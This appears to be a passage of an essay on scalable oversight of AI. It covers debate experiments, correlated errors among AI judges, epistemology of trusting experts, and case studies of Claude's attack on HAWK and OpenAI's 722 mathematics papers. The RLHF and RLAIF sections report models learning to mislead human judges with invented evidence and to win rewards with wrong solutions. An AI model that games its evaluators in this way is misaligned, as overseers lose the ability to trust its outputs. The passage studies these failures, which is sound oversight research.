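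Irving and colleagues generalise this with a theorem about computation. A judge who can only check short proofs can settle questions in NP, the class in which every "yes" answer has such a proof. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Real AI systems don't play perfectly, and the honest side might need an impossible amount of computing to defend a true answer. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) devised debates in which the honest side needs only a moderate amount of computing, even against a dishonest opponent with far more.

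In one small experiment in the 2018 paper, a program that could see only six pixels of each handwritten digit identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. It identified 88.9% when two AI agents arguing for different digits chose the pixels.

### Whether debate helps a weaker judge

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debates in ordinary language. The judges chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story they couldn't see. The debaters could read and quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

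| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

AI judges also became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser was more persuasive. This is a reason to prefer debate as systems improve. But the debaters' main advantage over the judges was that they had read the story, and a judge may need a different kind of help when a system can reason in ways the judge cannot.

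Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore tried nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions with nothing hidden from the judge. All the judges were AI models. Debate gave better results than a single adviser on every task. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was at best slightly better than letting the judge answer alone. On tasks where only the debaters could see a text, giving it to the judge worked better than holding a debate about it.

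The more recent *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps to explain when debate works. It used programming problems and visual puzzles that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. Hearing the critic as well as the proposer raised the judge's accuracy score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference for the other two pairs, in which the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

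Elasky and colleagues also found that a single criticism gave nearly all the benefit and that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This result supports the basic design of Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, in which a critic must point to a specific fault, but suggests that its five turns of argument may be unnecessary.

People may benefit from debate differently from the weak models that replace them in experiments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the participants started with a mistaken belief about the topic. The share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while a single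 adviser produced no improvement. Even after the debate, the share was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. In most settings, AI judges gained less than people did. The paper's title overstates this gap, since some models did improve. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a weak model responds to an argument as a person would, which Marro and colleagues' experiment has to assume.

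Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers settled their disagreement step by step instead of competing. The weakest judges did 6.3% better this way than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Critique-Resilient Benchmarking sends an allegation to a person only if the models disagree about it. This saves a great deal of human time, but if all the judges make the same mistake, no person will see it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often that happens when models judge which of two responses is better. They express the result as the number of independent judges that would provide as much information about the average error rate as the real ones do:

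$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. For ten judges built from five small open models, $\rho$ was 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The table compares three groups on a smaller set of 400 pairs of responses.

| Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of the majority | Equivalent independent judges |
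|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from small open models | 63% | 60.3% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 93.3% | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 91.5% | 3.8 |

If the three judges in the second row had made their mistakes independently, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The judges come from three different companies, yet their majority was barely more accurate than a single judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) had already reported that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and that AI judges favour answers from models similar to themselves.

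Researchers disagree about how much it helps to choose judges from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among the leading models. Having a model check its own work is even riskier. *QED* (2026), which describes a system that writes mathematical proofs, found that a model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, even when it checked them in a separate session.

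Marro and colleagues' panels mixed strong and weak models, and Hossain and colleagues found that such mixtures shared fewer errors than groups of leading models. No judge ruled on its own answer or criticism. But unanimous panels settled 576 of the allegations, and the published results do not show how many of those verdicts a person would have reversed. Testers could estimate this by having people review a random sample of those verdicts, along with some of the answers to which no critic objected.

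### When training makes wrong answers persuasive

Human judges also have weaknesses, and a model can learn to exploit them without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared the same models before and after this training. Thirty-five people each had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, and ten students each had ten minutes to judge a computer program.

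After the models were trained, people approved of their work more often, but the work was hardly more correct. On the questions about texts, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one form of training and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The trained models had learned to invent or select evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer, while the untrained models often contradicted themselves. The trained models' programs were harder to read, so the students relied on a few tests, and the faulty programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

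The models were small and the judges had little time, so the size of the effect may differ for current systems and careful experts. But the reward was the cause, since the models misled people far less when Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of a substitute for human approval.

Critique-Resilient Benchmarking has some protection against this, though critics can also learn to mislead. A critic can point out invented evidence that a hurried reader would miss, and the rule against obscurity penalises answers too convoluted to check.

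In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the trained model soon learned to convince the judge with wrong solutions, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When they also trained a critic to argue against the solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers.

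This worked only when criticisms had a length limit. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right, because length swayed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they can keep a critic from explaining a complicated error properly.

Nobody trained the models in Marro and colleagues' experiment to win its rounds. If developers start to compete for high ratings on such a benchmark, they will have a reason to train models to win, and the high share of sound allegations found in 2026 may fall.

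## How an outsider can judge between experts

Judging a single objection to a proof still takes some knowledge of mathematics. Most people who hear of a new result in mathematics, medicine or cryptography can't check any part of it, so they have to decide which specialists to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces this problem to Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, in which Socrates asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Anyone who knew medicine could question them both, but the people who most need a doctor usually don't know any medicine.

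### Why relying on others can be rational

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He might lack the talent for some, since he struggled with first-year calculus and doubts he could ever follow the evidence for relativity.

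Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe an expert's claim without being able to check it. Suppose a doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis, and the patient has good reasons to believe that the doctor does, such as the doctor's training and the tests the doctor ran. The patient then has a good reason to accept the diagnosis without understanding it. If we called this irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each of them could check a smaller share of what was known. A patient who rejects the diagnosis and works out their own is relying on a less informed opinion.

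Hardwig adds that the patient's reasons for believing the doctor are not evidence for the diagnosis, since the medical case for it is no stronger once the patient hears that the doctor has evidence for it. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this claim but agrees that people depend on experts. Almassi seems right, because a reliable doctor's word makes the diagnosis more probable for anyone who hasn't seen the test results.

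Neither view settles what a patient should do when two doctors disagree. Hardwig thought a layman could spot only the more obvious quacks. The patient can ask other doctors which of the two is better, but that means relying on even more experts.

### Judging the arguments

Goldman asks how a non-specialist without time to learn a field could justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other. He considers five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as credentials, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

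Non-specialists have trouble judging experts by their arguments, because many of the steps are claims that only a specialist can assess. Goldman thinks a non-specialist can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. This is weak evidence, because the non-specialist can't tell whether the answers are good. Quick and confident answers are even weaker evidence, since a well-coached witness can give them too.

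Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, proposes a test that requires less judgement. In her example, someone who denies evolution says that there are no fossils of animals in transition between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, with the hind limbs shrinking and the nostrils moving to the top of the head. When the denier repeats that there are no such fossils, anyone can see that this does not answer the palaeontologist.

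As Anderson acknowledges, the denier could have said that two of the animals were reptiles. This is false, but a non-specialist might mistake it for a valid reply. The test therefore exposes people who ignore objections, but not people who make up an answer.

### When a second expert adds something

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an expert who is right 80% of the time says it is true. The expert would say this 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so the odds that it is true rise from 1:1 to 4:1. If a second expert, equally accurate and fully independent, agrees, the odds rise to 16:1, or a probability of about 94%.

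If the second expert merely repeats whatever the first one says, the odds stay at 4:1. Goldman proves this by separating the two contributions. If $X$ and $Y$ stand for the two experts' endorsements of a claim $H$, the odds on $H$ are multiplied by

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not }H)}$$

A blind follower always agrees with the first expert, so the second fraction is 1 divided by 1, and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. Someone who agrees with the first expert in 40% of cases, whether the claim is true or false, also adds no evidence.

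Real experts usually fall somewhere between copying each other and judging independently. Suppose the second expert copies the first half the time and otherwise makes an independent judgement that is right 80% of the time. After the first expert has endorsed a claim, the second will agree 90% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false. The second expert's agreement therefore raises the odds that the claim is true from 4:1 to only 6:1.

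A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. If ten experts who all repeat the same teacher reject a claim and two independent experts accept it, the ten together provide 4:1 evidence against the claim and the two provide 16:1 evidence for it. Overall, the odds are 4:1 that the claim is true, although a non-specialist who only counted the experts on each side would reject it.

Experts can be independent without working separately, as long as the second expert had a chance of noticing a mistake by the first. The second expert might run a different experiment, or might study the first expert's reasons, look for flaws and find none. When experts defer to one another instead, their agreement is less informative to everyone else. Dellsén therefore argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that thinking for oneself is a suitable ideal for people who serve as experts, even if the rest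 of us should often defer to them.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The principle has at least one important exception. The calculation above assumes we know that the first expert is right 80% of the time. If we don't know how good that expert is, and the follower chose carefully among several candidates, the choice is evidence of how good the expert is. For example, a family doctor who always accepts a certain surgeon's opinion may have seen how the surgeon's patients fared. But a hundred people who follow the surgeon on the family doctor's recommendation add no further evidence.

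Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. A university awards a degree when established experts judge that the student has mastered their methods and accepts what they regard as the basic facts. An outsider can therefore use a degree to tell a trained astrologer from an untrained one, but not to tell whether astrology works.

### Interests and biases

Non-specialists can often find out who pays an expert. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on the economics of new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

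A reader who must choose between two conflicting reports, and knows only who sponsored them, has a reason to prefer the nonprofit's. But the gap doesn't show that any particular company-funded report was wrong. Companies may also have chosen to fund studies of their more promising drugs, which would explain part of the gap without any distortion.

A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to detect. Researchers who compete with other fields for money may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence. Asking more of them or checking their credentials won't help, because the people who agree with them and train them have the same interest.

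### Checking a record one could not have produced

Goldman considers track records perhaps the best source of evidence, but they seem to raise Socrates' problem again. An outsider apparently has to know the right answers to know how often an expert has been right.

His solution is that a question can be beyond non-specialists at one time and easy for them later. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Few people can work out today whether this is true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can check by looking up. An astronomer whose predictions of this kind keep coming true must have some knowledge that other people lack.

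(Goldman's example happens to be false, and we don't have to wait until 2130 to find out. A solar eclipse can occur only at new moon, as one did on 8 April 2024. The date in Goldman's example is 38,729 days later, or about 1,311½ lunar months of 29.53 days, so the moon will be nearly full.)

Outsiders can judge repairs, like predictions, by their results. A driver who doesn't know why a car won't start can still see whether it starts after the mechanic has worked on it. Blind predictions, such as those in the protein contest CASP, make an expert's record more convincing because nobody can change them after seeing the answer.

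Luck can explain a run of right answers when the questions are easy to guess. Someone who guesses on ten yes-or-no questions has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. But if a thousand people guess, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 62%, and we may hear only about that person. Goldman notes that many expert tasks are much harder to get right by guessing. A doctor may have to choose among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a workable series of steps among countless possible ones.

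Track records also support the other kinds of evidence, because once a few experts have proved themselves, non-specialists have a reason to trust the people those experts train and the colleagues they recommend. But a record is often unavailable. A juror can't leave the courtroom to check how often each expert witness has been right, and someone who has just announced a new kind of result may have no record on similar questions.

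### Anderson's checklist

Anderson wanted criteria that a person with a high-school education and access to the web could use. Her criteria cover four matters:

- **Expertise.** She ranks people on eight levels, from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to leaders of the field in question. Their opinions should count for much more once they regularly publish research in the field, and more again if other experts build on their work.
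- **Honesty.** Warning signs include payment from someone with a stake in the claim, earlier misconduct, selective use of data and misrepresenting opponents.
- **Responsibility.** An expert should answer criticism and let others check the work. It counts against experts if they withhold data or methods without good reason, avoid peer review, or go to the press before presenting their case to other experts.
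- **Consensus.** Non-specialists can look for reviews of the published research, surveys of experts, and reports by bodies such as national academies of science.

Anderson tried these criteria on climate change by following the first results of a web search, which led to a survey of scientific papers. Of those papers, 75% accepted that people are warming the climate, 25% took no position on recent climate change, and none rejected the idea. A non-specialist could find this in minutes without understanding any climate science.

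The criteria work well here because thousands of scientists had studied the question for decades. When experts have not yet reached a consensus, Anderson advises suspending judgement. This is sensible, but it gives little help with a result announced last week, which few experts have examined and someone may have to act on.

### How well people use these cues

Surveys in the United States found a gap between public opinion on climate change and the scientific consensus, even though evidence of the consensus was easy to find. Anderson blames irresponsible news media, social circles divided by political party, and "cultural cognition", the tendency to judge risks by one's cultural values and distrust experts whose findings are inconvenient. On this account, people can identify trustworthy experts but often aren't disposed to.

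Her demonstration doesn't fully establish that ordinary readers can judge between experts. A philosopher who already knew what to look for did the search, so it shows that the information is available, but not that an ordinary reader would weigh it correctly.

Experiments in which people judged debates between AI models provide some direct evidence. People chose the right answer far more often in Khan and colleagues' experiment than in Carro and colleagues', where they did only slightly better than guessing. The tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason is that Khan and colleagues' judges could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. People may judge between experts much better when the arguments contain something they can check. Neither experiment tested credentials, interests or track records, since the participants had only the arguments to judge by.

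### Fields that give outsiders no test

Nguyen argues in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* that outsiders have no track record by which to judge some entire fields. Number theory is one example, because a non-mathematician can't tell a good proof from nonsense. Aeronautical engineering does have a visible track record. Few passengers can follow an engineer's calculations, but they know that planes rarely crash, so they have a reason to trust the profession and the licences it grants.

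If outsiders can't test a field directly, they may still be able to test another field that relies on it. Non-specialists can't judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that nuclear reactors work. Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if it has neither a test that outsiders can use nor a link to a field with such a test. Morality and art are the most likely examples. Someone with poor moral judgement won't recognise good moral advice, and no other field seems to depend on moral experts being right.

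The most serious difficulty for Goldman's account is that outsiders may be unable to check experts' track records. His other sources of evidence depend partly on those records. If no one outside a field can check the track record of any of its experts, the field's credentials and internal agreement show only that its members approve of one another.

Nguyen thinks expert advice can still be useful in such fields, because people who know a little can often recognise someone who knows more. If a colleague's objections repeatedly persuade you to change your mind, you have a reason to think that the colleague reasons better than you do, even though you assess the objections with your own judgement. But people with bad judgement may choose bad advisers, whose advice makes their judgement worse. Nguyen calls this a "runaway echo chamber", and it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.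 Opponents in these fields also can't settle a dispute by asking the experts, because each side will choose different ones.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* recommends giving up on the question of how novices can judge between experts. That seems too pessimistic for most scientific and technical fields, which are rarely cut off completely from the outside world. Even number theory is used in encryption, and proof assistants can now check individual theorems. But such links mostly support trust in a field as a whole, and don't help much when two of its respected members disagree about a new result.

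### The HAWK withdrawal

Goldman discusses experts' interests mainly as a reason for distrust, but they can also be a reason to trust experts who say something that damages their own interests. One example comes from cryptography, where most people can't follow the arguments.

HAWK is a method for producing digital signatures, which computers use to confirm that a message or website is genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers and entered it in a contest run by NIST, the US agency that sets standards for these signatures. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, HAWK was one of nine methods to reach the third round, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*.

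The method relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in a space with hundreds of dimensions. HAWK starts with a simple lattice and disguises it, and an attacker who can undo the disguise can forge signatures. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had shown that knowing a certain kind of symmetry of the lattice would let an attacker undo the disguise much faster, but nobody had found a symmetry of that kind that an attacker could use.

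On 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a faster attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme. A researcher who did not specialize in lattices supervised the work, which took about 60 hours and cost around $100,000. For HAWK-256, a small version intended as a target for attackers, the attack cut the estimated work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The two versions meant for real use remained impractical to attack, but they were much weaker than the designers had believed.

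At first, non-specialists had to rely mostly on the word of Anthropic, which sells Claude. The company had published code that recovers a HAWK-256 key in an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, but The Hacker News (2026) could not find anyone outside the company who had reproduced the result. Later on 29 July, HAWK's designers confirmed that the attack roughly halves the size of the central calculation an attacker has to do, and withdrew HAWK from the contest. Doubling its parameters would have restored its security, but they said this would make it uncompetitive.

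HAWK's designers were among the people best able to find a mistake in the attack, and nobody had a stronger motive to find one. They had published the method in 2022, and it had just reached the third round. Anthropic had shown them the attack in June, so they had more than a day to examine it.

The odds calculation shows why such an admission is such strong evidence. Suppose the designers would concede 70% of the time if the attack worked, but only 1% of the time if it didn't. Their concession would move even odds to 70:1. Suppose Anthropic would announce the attack 90% of the time if it worked and 30% of the time if its researchers had overlooked a mistake. The announcement alone would move even odds only to 3:1. These percentages are invented, but the concession would be the stronger evidence under any plausible figures.

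The designers had kept HAWK in the contest after four other researchers published a more drastic attack in June. That attack would have broken HAWK completely if several unproven assumptions were true. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, describes testing the attack with the help of AI models. A crucial step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a tiny version of the problem and in none of 51 trials when the size doubled. Saarinen traced the failure to one of the assumptions, so the designers were right not to withdraw HAWK over the June paper.

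A non-specialist who judged HAWK by its designers' arguments could easily have gone wrong. The designers proved that anyone who could forge HAWK signatures could also solve a certain mathematical puzzle. *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains that this proof is still correct, but the puzzle is easier than the designers had estimated.

### What the designers did not concede

The withdrawal shows that the attack works, but not how much credit Claude deserves, which the designers and Anthropic disagree about. Anthropic wrote that Claude can do cryptographic research "at the level of top experts". In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close and that the last step is often easier than finding the right direction. Daniël van Gent, who had worked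 on the symmetry with Pulles, thought that only "one modest step" had been missing.

Both sides have something to gain from their version. Anthropic benefits if Claude's achievement seems large, while the designers and their colleagues may prefer to think they had nearly found the attack themselves. Pulles is also one of the ten designers on NIST's list. Saarinen, who was on neither team, supports Ducas on one point, saying the HAWK team already knew most of the ingredients.

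Leiden University also reports that a person reached similar results later that week. Anthropic's attack was public by then, so this is only weak evidence that people would soon have found it without AI.

By contrast, another admission is evidence of the AI's ability. Cong Ling, one of the four researchers behind the failed attack in June, had also worked on an earlier approach that might have led to a result like Claude's. In a message that Saarinen reproduces, Ling told other cryptographers that AI had exposed the mistake in the June paper and had found the HAWK attack first: "Apparently, we were outpaced by AI in both cases." Ling had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since he was conceding that AI had beaten his own team twice.

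## OpenAI's 372 mathematical results: what an outsider could infer

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers at once, on 372 open problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The papers came from an AI model that the public could not use. They covered too many fields for any one team to judge, whereas HAWK's designers had weeks to examine a single attack on a method they knew better than anyone. Someone without mathematical training could still learn a good deal about the release over the following weeks, mostly from what other people had counted and checked.

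### What OpenAI published

The result that attracted most attention was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the unproven Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's model proved that none of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros has a real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, explain that mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". Another paper proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a good approximate answer is hard to compute.

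OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the company also said that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI stated that its standard procedure had not produced the quasi-Riemann result. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, and Leech and colleagues found prompts for only those ten.

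OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

### Papers, problems and theorems

News reports gave different totals, partly because they counted different things. A problem can take more than one paper to solve, and a paper can contain several theorems. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises an article in The Verge, gave a total of 719 papers instead of 722, probably because OpenAI had withdrawn three by then. A month later Kevin Buzzard, whose four questions about Lean proofs helped people check the Riemann proof, published his own figures on his blog, the Xena Project. The table compares the main counts. Where a source gives only a percentage, the count is calculated from it.

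| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about 4,000 | problems given to the model | TechSpot |
| 372 | problems with a reported result | Retraction Watch |
| about 234 | problems reported as fully solved (63%) | Leech and colleagues |
| about 100 | problems solved in special cases (27%) | Leech and colleagues |
| 722 | papers published on 6 October | Retraction Watch |
| 300 | main results that OpenAI said it had put into Lean | Signal Desk |
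| about 325 | papers with some Lean code (45%) | Xena Project |
| 290 | theorems with Lean code | Xena Project |
| about 38 | of those 290, theorems whose code does not state the paper's main result | Xena Project |

The claim "372 problems solved" is therefore wrong even by OpenAI's own account. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) says more carefully that the results either resolve the problems or make substantial progress on them.

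The Lean figures are harder to reconcile. OpenAI was still adding code after the release, so the counts may differ because they were made on different dates. If about 38 of the 290 theorems lack code for the main result, about 252, or 35% of 722, have it. That would fit the "about a third" in *Transformation*, Konstantin Kakaes's weekly column in Quanta Magazine. But Buzzard's finding seems inconsistent with the report that OpenAI had formalised 300 main results. He adds that OpenAI never claimed the code always covered the main theorem, and he thinks the company published while some formalisations were incomplete.

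Paper 194 shows how this could mislead someone. It announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, and comes with Lean code. The main theorem in the code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls that already an impressive achievement, but it is not the conjecture. A reader who knew only that the paper had Lean code would probably have assumed that a computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

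### Why the number of attempts matters

To judge a company's list of solved problems, a reader needs to know how many problems were attempted, because a company that solves ten out of ten can publish the same ten papers as one that solves ten out of ten thousand. OpenAI reported results from its model on 372 of about 4,000 problems attempted, or 9%. The rate is about 6% if we count only the problems reported as fully solved.

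The number of problems attempted also affects the estimate of computing used per result. If the average of three hours covers only successful attempts, and failures took just as long, OpenAI used about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing for every problem on which it reported a result. For its previous batch, ten solutions published at the start of August, OpenAI put the cost of finding them at roughly $2,000, in a statement quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That low figure leaves out whatever the company spent on problems the model failed to solve.

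How the model fails also affects how many of the published results are wrong. Suppose it solves 350 of the 4,000 problems and writes a plausible but wrong proof for each of the rest. A check that catches 99% of the wrong proofs still lets through about 36, so roughly 9% of the published results would be wrong. If the model instead gave up on the problems it couldn't solve, far fewer errors would get through the same check. A reader can't infer from OpenAI's total which case is closer to the truth.

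An outsider also can't tell from a total how OpenAI chose the problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate of 9% with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. That fall would be alarming if the lists were equally hard, but a longer list may have included more problems that were out of reach, so the number of problems on a list is useful only to someone who also knows which problems they were.

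### Arguments, agreement and credentials

The experts' arguments, the first of Goldman's five sources of evidence, were of almost no direct use to an outsider, because even specialists struggled to follow them. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI and said its citations were often irrelevant. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her comments on his blog (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

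An outsider could at least see how OpenAI responded to objections. On 7 October the company withdrew three papers because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on the same construction. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues counted 14 other papers that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics. Prompt public corrections count in OpenAI's favour by Anderson's standard of responsibility, though they cover only the mistakes somebody had found.

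Many people seemed to agree. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection on a mathematics blog, includes Tim Santens's remark that he had thought of the quasi-Riemann result as "complete science fiction". But most of these people were reacting to a list of results, and hardly anyone had worked through a proof. Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the results had yet been understood by any human. Henry Wilton, who works on several of the problems, had not looked at any of the papers in detail. He found the quality of the writing very uneven and expected the checking to take months.

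These first reactions are good evidence of how much the results would matter if correct. They add very little evidence that the results are correct, since the mathematicians were relying on the same announcement and Lean code as everyone else.

The papers had no named authors whose credentials a reader could look up. OpenAI wrote that it had drawn on advice from a group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, whose members include the eminent mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. The advice concerned how to publish results, so it was not an endorsement of the proofs, and OpenAI did not take all of it. TechSpot reported that the group asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models, and that OpenAI replied that such testing was important and would continue.

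More than two dozen Fields Medal winners had also signed an open letter about AI companies' work in mathematics, warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. Given the signers' credentials, an outsider should take the warning seriously, but it concerns the effect on mathematics and gives no reason to think that any particular proof is wrong.

### Interests on both sides

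OpenAI sells AI models and benefits from a reputation for making discoveries. It helped assemble the advisory group that it calls independent. It also decided which problems to try, what to publish and which prompts to disclose. Its commercial interest therefore matters most for the parts of its account that only the company could know.

The critics had interests too. Open problems give mathematicians goals and a way to measure progress, and Wilton accused OpenAI of being willing to "wash away" the community's structures for money. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson, who also wants AI companies to behave better, replied that anyone is free to work on a mathematical problem, and that the group had given no reason why holding back would serve the public rather than mathematicians' careers. He seems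 right about that. But readers can check the complaints about missing information regardless of who made them.

One of Wilton's complaints was that OpenAI had not shared how it selected the problems or how often the model failed. The complaint about failures is overstated, because the company had published the approximate number of attempts. But a scientist would need much more than a single overall number to study the failures.

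### OpenAI's record, and the ten Erdős problems of 2025

A year earlier, in October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, whose website catalogues the problems, pointed out within days that the model had found solutions in papers already published, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026). Bloom's site lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, so the list can include problems that someone solved long ago. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted the post, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* also notes.

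The solutions were right, and finding them in obscure papers was useful work. The mistake was presenting them as new. Correcting it didn't require finding an error in the mathematics, since anyone can understand that an earlier paper containing a solution proves the solution isn't new. But it still took Bloom to notice, because an outsider wouldn't have known that an "open" label on his site was weak evidence that a problem was unsolved.

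OpenAI's later record on correctness is better. In February 2026 the company acknowledged that research-level proofs are hard to check without expert review, and it lowered its own count of correct First Proof answers after mathematicians objected to one. In May an internal model found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes as simple to explain and mathematically deep. Bloom put his name to a paper verifying the result. Because he had criticized OpenAI the previous autumn, his agreement was stronger evidence than that of someone who had always praised the company.

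OpenAI's record on giving credit is worse. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* covered complaints about the ten results from August. In September, after OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, Kakaes reported a controversy over who deserved the credit. In October, an outsider therefore had more reason to trust OpenAI's claim that a proof was right than its account of where the ideas came from.

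### Five different claims

A headline such as "AI solves hundreds of major open problems" combines five claims: that the results are correct, new, and important, that AI produced them alone, and that they are typical of what the system can do. Evidence for one claim may be irrelevant to another. The Erdős solutions of 2025, for example, were correct but not new.

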